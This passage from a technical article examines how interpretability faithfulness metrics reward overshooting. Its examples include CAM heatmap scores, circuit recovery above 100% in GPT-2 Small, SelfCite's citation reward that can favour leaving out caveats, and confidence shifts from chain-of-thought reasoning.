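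Fake-CAM scores poorly on Average Gain because its increases in confidence, though frequent, are tiny. On ResNet-50, it had an Average Increase of 46.0% but an Average Gain of only 1.6%. But a higher Average Gain counts as better, so large overshoots score better than small ones.

Opti-CAM, which Zhang and colleagues introduced alongside it, pursues this goal directly. For each picture, it adjusts the channel weights to make the network's score for the masked picture as high as possible, and it does not cap that score at the original confidence. On ResNet-50, it reached an Average Increase of 92.8% and an Average Gain of 68.8%, compared with 56.7% and 26.6% for Score-CAM. The search for persuasive words in the previous section did much the same with text.

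Sicre, one of Opti-CAM's creators, acknowledges in the slides *Visual interpretability* (2023) that all three measures are "aligned with our optimization objective". Zhang and colleagues tested Opti-CAM on ResNet-50 with two measures it does not optimise, insertion and deletion, and it did worse than every other real method they tested. Insertion restores a blurred picture starting with the most important pixels, and deletion removes those pixels first. Sicre objects that both measures use unnatural pictures and favour small, concentrated maps.

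Opti-CAM's maps also did more than remove the background. When Zhang and colleagues kept only the part of each map outside the object's bounding box, VGG-16 became more confident on 47.1% of pictures, compared with 18.6% when they kept only the part inside it.

Scores from different papers are also hard to compare. For Grad-CAM with VGG-16 on ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues report an Average Increase of 40.6%, while Poppi and colleagues report 5.92%. Gaps between papers can be far larger than the differences between methods that the measure is supposed to reveal.

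### What papers in 2025 and 2026 report

Average Increase is still in use. *JAFAR* (2025), which presents a way to sharpen a network's coarse grids, reports it with Average Drop, Average Gain and ADCC. *Learn to Rank* (2026) reports it under the name Percentage of Increase in Confidence, averaged over three ways of filling the masked areas (black, the mean colour and a blur). *AGRI-Fidelity* (2026) applies it to sound, as a baseline for judging audio explanations of poultry disease detection.

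Some of this work still treats a rise in confidence as a sign of faithfulness. *AgroVisNet* (2026), a September paper on plant diseases, ranks Grad-CAM as more faithful than Grad-CAM++ partly because Grad-CAM raised confidence more often. The documentation for Xplique, a toolbox for explaining models, also treats a rise as a sign of faithfulness. According to DEEL's *Average Increase in Confidence*, a high score means that the selected features are often sufficient for the prediction or "even more predictive than the full input".

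Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues report neither Average Drop nor Average Increase in *SVD-Fusion CAM* (November 2026), citing the flaw that Zhang and colleagues identified. They use insertion and deletion instead, and check how well each map overlaps with the annotated object. They also scramble the network's weights to see whether the map changes, as it should if it depends on what the network learned. They warn that a faithful map may miss the annotated object if the network relied on the object's surroundings.

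*CASE* (2025) removes the most important 5% of the picture and measures how far confidence falls, which is a form of comprehensiveness. Cai and colleagues keep only the top-ranked pixels, briefly retrain the network on the resulting pictures and measure its accuracy. Their quickest version retrains only the final layer, which keeps the network closer to the original.

Domeniconi and colleagues replace Average Drop in the ADCC formula with a measure called ROAD, and call the new combined score ARCC. ROAD removes 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the pixels, once starting with the least important and once starting with the most important. Its score is the model's confidence in the first case minus its confidence in the second, averaged over the four percentages. Fake-CAM-style maps and HalfCAM both scored low on ARCC. The team tested the measures on artificial pictures of shapes, in which the background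 carried no information about the answer. ARCC agreed best with the known correct maps, and Average Drop agreed worst.

Insertion and ROAD can still give a heatmap a higher score for raising confidence above its level on the full picture. Suppose a network is 60% confident on the full picture and 10% confident without the half of the pixels that the heatmap ranks as most important. If removing the other half leaves confidence at 60%, the ROAD difference is 50 points, but if it raises confidence to 95%, the difference is 85 points. Insertion adds up confidence as the pixels return, so it also gives a higher score to a heatmap whose first few pixels raise confidence above 60%.

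## Circuits that prefer the right answer more strongly than the full network

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers propose as the part that produces some behaviour, whereas highlights and heatmaps select parts of an input. To test a circuit, researchers keep the input whole and disable the rest of the network. The circuit overshoots if it then prefers the right answer more strongly than the full network did.

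### The indirect-object task

Much of this research uses one small task. A language model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" and has to supply the next word. The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. Kevin Wang and colleagues identified the best-known circuit for this task by hand in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 117 million parameters. The circuit includes 26 attention heads, components that move information from one position in the text to another.

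Researchers ablate, or disable, a component by replacing its output with another value and running the rest of the network as usual. Zero is the simplest replacement, but the component may never produce it in normal use. Many researchers therefore use the component's output on a corrupted sentence, or its average output over many of them. A corrupted sentence has the same structure as the original but names three different people, as in "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for", so it has no right answer. This replacement removes the information about which name appears twice but keeps the information that a name should come next.

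Researchers usually measure a circuit's success by its logit difference. Logits are the raw scores that go into softmax, here one for each possible next word. The logit difference is the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". If those were the only two words available, it would equal the log-odds of "Mary", so it can be read like the weights in the flu example. Researchers divide the circuit's logit difference by the full network's to get the percentage recovered. At 100%, the circuit prefers "Mary" as strongly as the full network does.

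### How recovery exceeds 100%

Suppose the components of a network make these contributions to the logit difference. The figures are invented.

| Component | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Head A | +2.0 |
| Head B | +1.2 |
| Head C | +0.8 |
| Head D | −1.5 |
| Rest of the network | +0.5 |

The full network's logit difference is 3.0. Considering only the two names, this gives "Mary" a probability of 95.3%, or odds of about 20 to 1. A circuit of heads A, B and C has a logit difference of 4.0, so it recovers 133% of the full network's difference. It gives "Mary" a probability of 98.2%, or odds of about 55 to 1. Adding head D to the circuit lowers the difference to 2.5 and recovery to 83%.

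Head D plays the same role as the negative test in the flu example, and omitting it causes the overshoot. GPT-2 Small has heads like this. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes the "negative name mover" heads in the published circuit as harmful to performance. These heads may still be useful to the model in general, since lowering confidence helps whenever the favoured answer is wrong.

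Components in a real network interact, so their contributions do not simply add up. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) describes several of these interactions. One is through layer normalisation, which rescales the combined output of earlier components to a standard size. If ablation shrinks that output, the rescaling amplifies whatever is left. Other components can also compensate for a missing one. As with deleted words, a recovery of 133% may therefore reflect the loss of components that opposed the right answer, a side effect of the removal, or both.

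### One circuit, many recovery scores

Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit recovered 87% of GPT-2 Small's logit difference. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the test with small changes to the method and got very different numbers.

The largest change concerned what to ablate. Wang and colleagues had specified their circuit as a set of connections, each applying at particular positions in the sentence, but they tested it by ablating whole components. This leaves every connection between the circuit's own heads intact, including ones the circuit does not list. When Miller and colleagues ablated all the unlisted connections instead, median recovery rose well above 100%. They call this concerning because their test is closer to what Wang and colleagues had proposed. The rise also suggests that some of the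 unlisted connections had been weakening the preference for "Mary".

Other choices mattered too:

- Replacing outputs with those from a single corrupted sentence gave lower recovery than replacing them with an average, although the difference was statistically significant only when they ablated whole components.
- Recovery rose steadily as the average included more corrupted sentences.
- Ablating at every position in the sentence gave lower recovery than following the positions specified in the circuit.
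- Recovery was higher for sentences that introduce the two names in one order than for those that use the other.

The percentage of the network's logit difference that a circuit recovers depends on whether the differences are averaged before or after computing percentages. Suppose the full network's logit differences on two sentences are 4.0 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3.0 and 1.0. Averaging the differences first gives 2.0 for the circuit and 2.05 for the network, a recovery of 98%. Computing the percentages first gives 75% and 1,000%, which average 538%. Wang and colleagues averaged the differences first. When Miller and colleagues computed a percentage for each sentence, a few were in the tens of thousands, and the middle half of the sentences spanned up to 50 percentage points. The circuit matches the network on average partly because large overshoots on some sentences offset shortfalls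 on others.

Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation helps define the task. They show this with a tiny network built to report what share of the characters so far are the letter x. One of its connections carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. Replacing its value with the one from a corrupted input changes nothing, so the circuit can leave the connection out. Replacing the value with zero destroys the information, so the circuit must include it. Each circuit is correct only for the ablation used to test it. Similarly, a circuit for the indirect-object task needs to include the components that make the network produce a name at all only if the ablation would otherwise disable them. A recovery above 100% therefore depends on both the circuit and the method used to disable the rest of the network.

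### Why ACDC uses KL divergence

Researchers can also use recovery to find a circuit, in which case a preference for high scores affects which components they keep. Conmy and colleagues automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC, which represents GPT-2 Small as about 32,000 connections and works backwards from the output. At each connection, ACDC substitutes the value from a corrupted input, and it permanently removes the connection if the chosen score worsens by less than a set threshold.

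If a higher logit difference counts as better, the score gives no reason to keep head D, because removing it from the full example network raises the difference from 3.0 to 4.5. Likewise, Conmy and colleagues' runs on the indirect-object task never recovered the negative heads when they optimised logit difference.

An obvious remedy is to aim for the full network's own logit difference and treat a deviation in either direction as an error. Conmy and colleagues tried this and found it unstable, because the value of one component depends on which others have already been removed. In the example, removing head C while D is still present takes the difference from 3.0 to 2.2, further from the target, so the algorithm keeps C. If D has already been removed, removing C takes the difference from 4.5 to 3.7, closer to the target, so the algorithm discards C. The resulting circuit therefore depends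 on the order in which the algorithm visits the connections. The logit difference can swing widely in practice. In one run of an early version that maximised it, it ranged from 1.5 to 5.0, against a reference value of 3.55.

Conmy and colleagues settled on KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(w) × log(P(w)/Q(w))

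Here P(w) is the full network's probability for the next word w, Q(w) is the circuit's, and the sum runs over every word in the vocabulary. The result is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. If "Mary" and "John" are the only words, the circuit of heads A, B and C has a KL divergence of 0.017 from the full network. Adding head D lowers it to 0.007. KL divergence therefore ranks the four-head circuit above the three-head circuit, the reverse of the ranking by logit difference.

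KL divergence has weaknesses as a constraint, but it doesn't reward a circuit for being more confident than the full network. It also doesn't require a list of right and wrong answers, so it works for any next-word prediction.

Conmy and colleagues compared the two measures by checking how well ACDC, using each one, separated the connections in hand-made circuits from all the others. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. On the indirect-object task, ACDC scored 0.87 with KL divergence and 0.59 with logit difference. On a task about comparing years, it scored 0.85 with KL divergence and 0.46 with that task's own measure. However, an older pruning method did slightly better with logit difference than with KL divergence on the indirect-object task. The hand-made circuits may also contain mistakes. Conmy and colleagues call KL divergence the "least flawed"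 of the measures they tried.

Even with KL divergence, ACDC recovered the negative heads only when the threshold was very small. The example suggests why. The full network already gives "Mary" 95%, so removing head D can't raise that probability much, and the resulting divergence is only 0.034. Removing head A creates a divergence of 0.17, although A's contribution is only a third larger than D's. At a threshold of 0.1, ACDC would keep A and discard D.

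### Two scores from the same curve

By 2025, researchers were using "faithfulness" for two aims. Some wanted to find the components that help a network do a task, and others wanted to find every component that affects the result, whether it helps or hurts. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that explain the internals of language models, scores each aim separately. It tests methods on the indirect-object task, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question, using four models from GPT-2 Small to the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1.

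Both scores start from a version of recovery:

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

In this formula, m is the logit difference, C is the circuit, N is the full network and ∅ is the fully ablated network. Subtracting m(∅) removes any preference that remains after full ablation. A value of 0 means the circuit recovers nothing, and 1 means it has the same logit difference as the full network.

Many methods give each connection an importance score instead of proposing a single circuit. Mueller and colleagues therefore build circuits of ten sizes from each method's scores, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and plot f against size. They then measure two areas:

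- *CPR*, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the curve, ∫ f dk, where k is the fraction of connections in the circuit and runs from 0 to 1. Higher is better.
- *CMD*, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve and 1, ∫ |1 − f| dk. Zero is best.

These three simplified curves show how the scores differ.

| f for circuits up to half the network | f for larger circuits | CPR | CMD |
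|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The curve that matches the network throughout has the best CMD, but the overshooting curve has a better CPR. CMD penalizes the overshoot in the second row and the shortfall in the third equally.

Half of the area comes from circuits that contain more than half of the network's connections, and only 1% comes from circuits that contain fewer than 1% of the connections. A high CPR therefore mostly reflects how networks perform with their unhelpful connections removed, and is weak evidence about the small circuits that people can study by hand.

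### How the rankings change

The most direct way to measure a connection's importance is to ablate it and record the effect, which Mueller and colleagues call edge activation patching. Attribution patching estimates those effects from gradients, which is much faster. Two refined versions average the gradient over several steps between the corrupted input and the original, with the steps taken either in the input or inside the network. Uniform Gradient Sampling (UGS) instead learns a mask over all the connections at once. Its objective has one term for keeping the masked network's outputs close to the full network's and another for keeping few connections.

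The table covers the three settings in which Mueller and colleagues could run all five methods: the indirect-object task on GPT-2 Small, the same task on Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), and a multiple-choice task on Qwen-2.5. Each cell gives CPR first and CMD second.

| Method | Indirect object, GPT-2 | Indirect object, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.25 / 0.75 | 0.28 / 0.72 | 0.27 / 0.73 |
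| Edge activation patching | 2.30 / 0.02 | 1.21 / 0.49 | 0.85 / 0.36 |
| Attribution patching | 1.20 / 0.03 | 0.26 / 0.15 | 0.85 / 0.07 |
| Averaged gradients (input steps) | 1.85 / 0.03 | 1.63 / 0.02 | 1.16 / 0.08 |
| Averaged gradients (internal steps) | 1.82 / 0.03 | 1.63 / 0.01 | 0.77 / 0.05 |
| UGS | 0.97 / 0.03 | 0.98 / 0.03 | 1.17 / 0.20 |

On GPT-2, UGS has the lowest CPR of the five methods, but its CMD is tied for second, 0.01 behind the best. Mueller and colleagues find this unsurprising, because UGS aims to preserve the model's behaviour, while the other methods can pick out the components with a positive effect. If the goal is to reproduce the network, UGS's CPR of 0.97 is close to ideal and edge activation patching's 2.30 is far too high.

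The pattern does not hold on the multiple-choice task, where UGS has the highest CPR in the table but only the fourth-best CMD. Training a mask to match the network does not guarantee that the resulting circuit will match it at each of the benchmark's fixed sizes.

The two numbers in a cell usually describe different circuits. For CPR, Mueller and colleagues add the connections with the highest scores first, so those with negative scores come last. For CMD, they rank connections by the size of the score, ignoring its sign. This is how edge activation patching can have a CPR of 2.30 and a CMD of 0.02 on the same task. For any one set of circuits, CPR can exceed 1 by no more than the CMD, because every overshoot also adds to the distance. The circuits with a CPR of 2.30 must therefore have a CMD of at least 1.30. For UGS, both orderings give the same circuits because all its scores lie between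 0 and 1.

A high CPR also doesn't guarantee that a method has found the right connections. Mueller and colleagues trained a small network to solve the indirect-object task with a circuit they knew in advance. They then scored each method on how well it separated the circuit's connections from the rest, where 1 is again perfect. Edge activation patching, which had the highest CPR on GPT-2, scored 0.28, below the 0.44 for random scores, while UGS scored 0.74. However, the CPR result and these scores come from different networks, and Mueller and colleagues note that they ran edge activation patching on fewer examples because it is slow.

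### The dispute over negative components

Mueller and colleagues call the two aims "valid but complementary". CPR suits researchers who want to know what promotes a behaviour, and CMD suits those who want the full algorithm behind it, including any unwanted behaviour.

Edin and colleagues object that under CMD a method is "penalized for correctly detecting negative components", meaning components that oppose the answer. If a method correctly gives such a component a large negative score, the benchmark adds it to the circuit early because of the score's magnitude. Recovery then falls and CMD gets worse.

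The earlier example supports them. We can treat the rest of the network as a fifth component and add components one at a time. One method uses the correct value of every contribution and adds the largest first, whatever its sign. A second method wrongly gives head D a score of zero and so adds it last.

| Components in the circuit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery, D scored correctly | 67% | 17% | 57% | 83% | 100% |
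| Recovery, D scored as zero | 67% | 107% | 133% | 150% | 100% |

The average distance from 100% is 35 points for the accurate method and 25 for the mistaken one. A method that has overlooked a component with a large effect can therefore get a lower CMD.

The problem is the order of assembly, because D is added before most of the heads whose effect it offsets. This doesn't make CPR a better test of whether a circuit reproduces the network. The second row has the higher CPR because D is missing from its middle three circuits. A method that correctly identifies D would get the same CPR by adding it last, so its scores would show that D matters, but the circuit a reader sees would leave D out. The reader would need D to understand why the network preferred "Mary" by 3.0 rather than 4.5.

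The comparison includes Edin and colleagues' own method, which changes how gradients flow backwards through the network so that they reflect the joint effect of components that can substitute for each other. Averaged over all the benchmark's settings, its CPR is 2.13, compared with 1.56 for the averaged-gradient method with input steps. Both methods average 0.07 on CMD. Edin and colleagues suggest that their method separates positive effects from negative ones more accurately, which would improve CPR but not CMD, because the benchmark ignores the sign of effects for CMD. They report the CPR results in the main text and the CMD results in an appendix.

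### A floor without a ceiling

Some researchers judge circuits by accuracy, and their rules also often limit error in only one direction. *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, August 2026) aims to make circuits smaller by changing the network. Each round removes the least important connections and trains a small set of added weights to compensate. The method accepts the cut only if accuracy is no more than five percentage points below the full network's and the model's general language ability hasn't deteriorated much. The accuracy rule therefore allows a circuit that does better than the full network.

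Accuracy also ignores confidence. On the indirect-object task, logit differences of 0.1, 3.0 and 4.5 all earn the same mark.

Senthil Kumar addresses part of this problem by training the added weights to minimise the KL divergence from the original model's predictions. Training them on the right answers could have let the model relearn the task through the surviving connections, in which case the circuit would no longer describe the original computation.

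Across four tasks and eight models, the condensed circuits had fewer connections than those from a standard search in 30 of 32 combinations, by a factor of about eight on average. They chose the same answer as the original model on a median of 96.5% of test examples. For the indirect-object task on GPT-2, the condensed circuit's KL divergence from the original model was 0.056, compared with 0.50 for a circuit of matched accuracy from the unmodified network. Equally accurate circuits can therefore differ greatly in how well they reproduce the model's probabilities.

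The KL divergence of 0.50 does not show whether that second circuit was too confident or not confident enough, because KL divergence has no sign. Reporting the logit difference as well would show which. The condensed circuit also comes from a retrained network, so it is open to the same objection as the text classifiers that Hase and colleagues retrained. With every connection switched on, the retrained networks were more accurate than the originals in 24 of 96 runs and less accurate in 42, although the median difference was zero.

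## Citations trained on a reward that leaves out the full document

Language models that answer questions about long documents often cite passages for each statement, and readers rely on those citations to check the answer. Like a highlight, a citation presents a small part of the input as the grounds for an output. *SelfCite* (Chuang, Cohen-Wang et al., 2025) trained a model to choose better citations, using the model's own probabilities as the reward. This method needs no human labels, but its reward does not depend on how strongly the full document supports a statement.

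### Probability drop and probability hold

The method numbers the sentences of a document. After each statement in its answer, the model lists the numbers of the sentences it is citing. Let C be the document, r a statement and E the cited sentences. The probability that the model writes r after reading C is p(r|C). The reward has two terms:

- *Probability drop* is log p(r|C) − log p(r|C without E). It is large if the model becomes much less likely to write the statement once the cited sentences are gone.
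- *Probability hold* is log p(r|E) − log p(r|C). It is high if the model is still likely to write the statement when it has only the cited sentences.

Drop is a logarithmic version of comprehensiveness. Hold is a logarithmic version of the sufficiency score with the sign reversed, so a positive hold corresponds to an overshoot.

When the two terms are added, log p(r|C) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

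reward = log p(r|E) − log p(r|C without E)

Chuang and colleagues note that the opposing terms "cancel out". The remaining formula compares the cited text with the rest of the document, but has no term comparing the support from the cited text with the support from the full document.

The cancellation makes the problem easy to see, but the problem would exist without it. Hold alone would also rank citations by p(r|E), for the same reason that ERASER's sufficiency score keeps improving past an exact match.

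### A citation that leaves out a caveat

Suppose a council report says 61% of people who answered a survey supported a new tunnel. Twenty pages later, it says only 4% of households answered. A model summarising the report writes, "Most residents support the tunnel." The model gives this statement a probability of 0.6 when it has the whole report and 0.2 when the cited text is removed.

One possible citation includes both sentences and gives the statement a probability of 0.6, the same as the full report. Another includes only the 61% figure and gives the statement a probability of 0.9. The last column of the table shows a variant of the reward that replaces hold with minus its absolute value, so a deviation in either direction lowers the reward.

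| Cited text | p(r\|E) | Drop | Hold | Drop + hold | Drop − \|hold\| |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sentences | 0.6 | 1.10 | 0.00 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| The 61% figure only | 0.9 | 1.10 | 0.41 | 1.50 | 0.69 |

Under the SelfCite reward, the citation without the caveat scores 1.50 and the one with the caveat scores 1.10. Under the variant, the citation without the caveat scores only 0.69, while the other still scores 1.10. Chuang and colleagues did not test this variant. They compared drop alone, hold alone and the sum of the two.

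The table assumes that removing either citation leaves a probability of 0.2, which makes the reward for the fuller one too high. Removing only the 61% figure leaves the low response rate in the report, where it still counts against the statement. Removing both sentences also removes that caveat, so the probability should not fall as far. If it falls to 0.3, the original reward for the fuller citation is only 0.69, and the gap between the two citations widens. Including the caveat reduces the reward in two ways, because it lowers p(r|E) and raises p(r|C without E).

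In that case the variant gives both citations 0.69. If removing both sentences left a probability of 0.4, the one-sided citation would still score higher under the variant, at 0.69 against 0.41. Penalising a positive hold would therefore only partly correct the reward, because drop is also higher for citations that leave contrary text behind.

### Training and results

Chuang and colleagues started with LongCite-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained to cite sentences. They first used the reward without further training. The model writes its answer as usual, then generates ten alternative citations for each statement, and the one with the highest reward replaces the original. Many of the ten are duplicates, so only about five are distinct on average.

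The method excludes any citation longer than 384 tokens unless it is a single sentence. Removing this limit increased the average citation length from 93 to 122 tokens and slightly reduced citation quality on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents. The limit discourages padding but does nothing to prevent omissions. Because caveats add tokens, a tight limit may even make citations more likely to omit them.

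The second stage trains the model to produce the better citations directly. For each of 2,000 document-question pairs, the researchers took the model's original answer and a copy with the highest-reward citations. They then trained the model to make the copy more likely, using SimPO, a method that learns from pairs of better and worse responses.

The selected citations tended to be slightly longer than the originals, so the model could have learned just to cite more. To prevent this, the researchers added random nearby sentences to the original citation when it was shorter than the selected one. Without this step, citations averaged 153 tokens, and their quality on HotpotQA was worse than before training. Training on 8,000 pairs instead of 2,000 also lengthened citations, to 195 tokens, and removed almost all of the improvement on HotpotQA.

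The main test was LongBench-Cite, which consists of questions and summarisation tasks on long English and Chinese texts. Its citation F1 score combines how fully the cited text supports each statement with how much of the cited text is relevant.

| Method | Citation F1 | Average citation length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| LongCite-8B | 73.8 | 83.5 |
| Choosing among ten citations | 77.5 | 93.4 |
| SimPO training | 77.9 | 105.7 |
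| SimPO training, then choosing among ten | 79.1 | 94.7 |
| Claude Citations, a commercial service | 81.3 | 88.8 |

Both terms contributed to the gain. When choosing among ten citations on HotpotQA, the model's F1 rose from 64.1 to 66.6 with drop alone, 67.0 with hold alone and 68.8 with their sum. In one example, the model had summarised a government report on privacy law, and its original citation missed a relevant sentence and included an irrelevant one. The citation with the highest reward corrected both mistakes.

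Neither stage rewards the model for writing more one-sided statements, because the two versions of each answer differ only in their citations. The answers' accuracy also hardly changed. If a statement mentions the low response rate, the reward favours citing the sentence about it, because the model is less likely to produce that wording without it. The risk is greatest when a statement already omits a caveat, because a one-sided citation then makes the omission harder for a reader to notice.

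### The probability of a sentence is not belief in it

Unlike the earlier cases, SelfCite measures how likely a language model is to write a particular sentence. A text classifier's probability for "positive" expresses its confidence in that answer, but the probability of a sentence also depends on its wording and on what else the model could have written.

A summary of a long report could continue in many ways, so any particular next sentence is unlikely. If the model is given only the sentence with the 61% figure, there is little else to write about, and "Most residents support the tunnel" becomes much more likely. Hold would then be positive even if the report contained no caveat.

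Whole sentences also leave much more room for probability to increase than the example suggests. A sentence's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a sentence of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.8, has a probability of about 1%. If the excerpt raises each token's probability to 0.9, the sentence's probability rises to about 12%, and hold is 2.4. Small changes in how predictable the wording is can therefore outweigh a real difference in evidence.

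Chuang and colleagues point out that hold can be positive or negative, but they do not report how often it is positive, and there seems to be no published measurement. Counting the positive cases would not show whether the citation left out counter-evidence or only made the statement's wording easier to predict. A better test would ask the model whether the statement is true, once with the full document and once with only the citation, and compare its probabilities of answering yes.

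### What happens when a model checks its answer against an excerpt

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test in *ContextCite* to find which sentences caused a model to write a statement. They removed random sets of sentences, typically about half at a time, and recorded the log-odds of the original statement each time. As few as 32 runs are enough to fit a formula that predicts these log-odds by adding up the weights of the sentences present. Most weights are zero because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences.

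A sentence that made the statement less likely could get a negative weight. But the paper's applications use only the highest-scoring sentences, so they would leave it out.

In one application, Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B on 1,000 questions from HotpotQA and 1,000 from Natural Questions, which pairs Google searches with Wikipedia articles. They gave the model the top-scoring sentences for its own answer (for HotpotQA, the whole of each short document that contained one of those sentences) and asked whether it could conclude that the answer was correct. The model's probability of saying yes separated right answers from wrong ones substantially better with the selected text than with the full context.

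This is good evidence that less text can lead to better judgements. But the measure, AUC, depends only on whether right answers rank above wrong ones. If the excerpts had raised every probability by the same amount, the AUC would not have changed, so we can't tell from this result whether the model also became overconfident.

Llama-3-8B also gave better answers when it answered again using only the selected text, even though those sentences had produced the original answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that the model sometimes finds the right sentences but misinterprets them because of irrelevant text. Removing that text helps in such cases, but not if the model chose the wrong sentences. A positive hold could have the same harmless cause. But much of the text in these two datasets is irrelevant to the question, so the results are weak evidence about documents in which the omitted text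 contains a caveat.

Removing sentences can also change the meaning of those that remain. In an example from the same paper, a text says that John lives in Boston, Charlie lives in New York, and "he" sometimes visits San Francisco. Without the sentence about Charlie, "he" refers to John. A citation that keeps only some of the sentences can change the meaning in the same way, which would affect hold.

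*Cited but Unused* (2026) raises doubts about drop as well. It tests whether the fall in a statement's probability after removing a passage shows where the statement came from. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this method scored between 0.541 and 0.667 across six models. ContextCite, tested on one model, scored 0.507. The paper's explanation is that removing a passage withdraws support from every possible answer at once, instead of making the model choose between them.

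*Attributing Response to Context* (2025) describes a measure that could identify a caveat. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare the model's next-word probabilities with and without each sentence in the document. Like the KL divergence used for circuits, this divergence has no sign, so a sentence that made the statement less likely can score as highly as one that made it more likely. To tell a caveat from supporting evidence, a reader would still need to know whether the sentence raised or lowered the statement's probability.

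### Judges that read only the cited text

LongBench-Cite cannot show whether training for a higher reward made the model leave out caveats. Its judge, GPT-4o, compares each statement with the sentences cited for it. In the tunnel example, the cited text would say that 61% of respondents were in favour but would not include the response rate, so GPT-4o could reasonably accept "Most residents support the tunnel." Citing the response rate as well could even lower the score, because the judge also checks whether each cited passage supports the statement, and a 4% response rate does not support it.

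The test also has a different aim from the reward. Chuang and colleagues want citations to identify the text that the model used, but the judge checks only whether the cited text supports the statement. A caveat that made the model less likely to write the statement affected its behaviour but doesn't support the statement.

*Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) had earlier used this kind of check as a training reward. The language model gained 0.2 points for each sentence that followed from its cited passages and lost 0.2 for each one that did not. A separate entailment model, which tests whether one text follows from another, scored each sentence. Its input was only the sentence and the cited passages, so an uncited passage could not affect this part of the reward, however strongly it contradicted the answer.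 SelfCite does run the language model on the uncited text, but contrary evidence there increases the reward.

In *CiteEval*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) criticise support checks for ignoring uncited sources. They note that the standard measure gives a citation full marks for recall whenever the statement follows from it, even if the model had a more reliable source available. They asked people to read all the retrieved passages, suggest changes to the citations and rate them from 1 to 5. They then built an automatic judge that follows the same steps.

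Across 1,000 answers, human ratings correlated at only 0.118 with the F1 measure from LongBench-Cite, compared with 0.668 for the new judge. The recall part of the older measure alone correlated at 0.526. Xu and colleagues suggest that the older measure overrates long answers because it gives full marks to statements that need no citation. This bias should matter less for SelfCite's first-stage gain, since the statements stay the same when the citations change.

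A judge that sees every retrieved passage can detect a missing caveat, but it also has to be instructed to look for one. Xu and colleagues allow three reasons for adding a citation: to supply missing evidence for the statement, to replace a weaker source or to make the answer more credible. None of these covers a passage that contradicts or qualifies the statement. The human raters followed the same guidelines, so the low correlation with their ratings is not evidence about omitted caveats either.

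### Caveats and contrary passages in 2026 studies

A judge that reads the whole cited page can catch some omissions. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) checked 761,495 citations from ten models that search the web. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, compared each citing passage with the page's text and scored it from 1 to 5. A score of 4, labelled "Amplified", means the page contains the claim but the model stated it more strongly or left out a critical qualifier.

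The headline finding that 30.6% of citations distort their sources does not include amplified claims. It counts only scores of 1 and 2, which are for claims that are absent from the page or only tangentially connected to it. Seo and colleagues report that most citations were either fully supported or fabricated, with few in between, which suggests that amplified claims were uncommon. But the judge saw one page at a time, so a claim that matched the cited page would get the top score even if another search result contradicted it.

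A lack of contradicting citations can reveal little about whether contrary evidence exists. *Negation is Not Semantic* (2026) describes a system that answers biomedical questions. Evaluators scored it partly on how many of its citations contradicted the claims they accompanied. None did, and the paper attributes this to precise selection of evidence. However, the team had run out of time to include the system's search for contradicting studies, so the model had received only supporting documents.

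None of these studies measures how often a model cites supporting passages but omits contrary ones it also retrieved, and there seems to be no published figure for this.

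## Chains of thought that raise confidence in right and wrong answers alike

A chain of thought can raise a model's confidence above its baseline, which is its confidence given the question alone. This can happen even when the chain of thought leaves nothing out, because the reasoning becomes part of the input for the model's answer. A highlight or a citation can raise confidence by leaving out counter-evidence.

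The most direct evidence comes from Welch and colleagues, who studied models that answer questions about pictures. Reasoning usually made these models more accurate on hard questions, but it made the probabilities they assigned to their answers much less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones.

### How reasoning makes its own conclusion predictable

A language model bases the probability of each token on all the text before it. If its reasoning about a picture ends with "so it must be 3 inches long", then "3 inches" is the obvious answer to write next, whatever the picture shows. The probability of the answer then mostly measures how well it fits the reasoning. Welch and colleagues call this *implicit answer conditioning*. In one of their examples, the right answer was 2 inches, but a model answered "3 inches" both with and without reasoning. Its confidence in the wrong answer rose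 sharply as the reasoning converged on it, and ended higher than it had been without reasoning.

They define the confidence shift as

Δs = s(ŷ | x, r) − s(ŷ | x)

Here x is the picture and question, r is the reasoning, ŷ is the answer the model gives after reasoning, and s is a score computed from the probabilities of the answer's tokens. If s is the probability of the whole answer, a positive shift is almost the same as an overshoot, except that an overshoot concerns the answer the model would have given without reasoning, and ŷ may be a different one.

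We should expect some increase in confidence when the answer comes from the reasoning itself. Suppose a model gives "A" a probability of 60% and "B" 40% without reasoning, then reasons about the question ten times. Six chains conclude "A", four conclude "B", and after each chain the model gives that chain's conclusion a probability of 100%. Every chain has raised the model's confidence in its answer, but the answers across the ten chains are still split 60% to 40%. The 100% accurately predicts what the model will write next, but it is a poor estimate of whether the answer is right.

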